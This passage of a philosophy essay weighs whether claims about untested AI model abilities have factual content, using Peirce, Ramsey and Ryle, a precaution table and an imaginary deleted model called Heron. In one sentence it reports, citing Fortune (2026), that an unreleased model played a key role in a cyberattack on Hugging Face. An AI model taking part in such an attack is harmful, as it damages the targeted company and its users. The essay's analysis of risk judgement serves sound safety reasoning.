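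Someone who follows Ramsey or Ryle can use the same figure without assuming such a fact exists. They would use 0.1 to express how far to trust the rule "if a criminal uses this model, expect the attack to succeed".

On Peirce's 1878 view, there is no fact about an ability that never shows itself. But if the company releases the model, people will use it, and whether an attack happens next spring will be an ordinary matter of fact. The probability p can then be a forecast of that attack, just as calling a stone on the sea floor brilliant can be a forecast of how it will look if someone fishes it up tomorrow.

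The forecast is slightly awkward because p is the probability of harm *without* the precaution, and a company that takes the precaution is never in that situation. But while the company is still deciding, both courses are open as far as anyone knows. That was all Peirce meant by "possible" at the time, so he could compare the two forecasts and choose.

All three accounts therefore support the precaution in the same rows of the table. One could object that the dispute over untested behaviour then makes no practical difference, and so seems meaningless by Peirce's own maxim, like the dispute over communion wine. The objection seems largely right for decisions about models that people are going to use.

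### Right, or merely lucky

A model that its developer withdraws before anyone uses it is a better test of the objection, though not every withdrawn model is suitable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. That model had already shown some of what it could do, so a claim that it could take part in such an attack doesn't depend on untested behaviour.

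Heron, the imaginary model that its company deleted untested, is a more useful example. Suppose the company considered a secure server, put p at 0.01, and decided the server wasn't worth its cost. Heron then stayed in the office for a week, no thief came, and the company erased it. An inspector may ask whether the estimate of 0.01 was reasonable. On all three accounts, she can answer by looking at what the company knew about Heron and the office locks.

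She may also ask whether the company was right about Heron or just lucky. If Heron couldn't have broken into the bank, a thief would have gained little by stealing Heron. If it could have, the bank was safe only because nobody stole it. A realist sees two different histories, even though the recorded events are the same in both. On the 1878 view, "right" and "lucky" are two ways of arranging those events. A follower of Ramsey can call the company lucky, but only by applying a rule about models like Heron, and someone with a different rule might call it right.

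The inspector might care for a practical reason: the same team will judge the company's next model. Suppose the team has declared 20 models safe, of which 12 went into use without doing harm and 8 were deleted untested. She would like to treat the 12 as a fair sample of the team's judgements. But if managers tended to delete the models that made them nervous, the 8 may have been more dangerous than the 12, and the team's record may look better than it should. This worry seems to be about what the deleted models could have done.

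Someone who holds the 1878 view can restate the worry as a forecast that the team will do worse if managers stop deleting models that make them nervous. The forecast is enough for deciding how far to trust the team next time, but it doesn't help establish what the company exposed the bank to last year.

That question could matter if a law punished companies for endangering the public as well as for careless estimates. The company's lawyer might then argue that Heron, however badly guarded, could never have found the flaw. On the 1878 view, the lawyer would only be proposing a more convenient way to talk about a deleted model, but a court would surely treat the argument as a defence that could be true or false.
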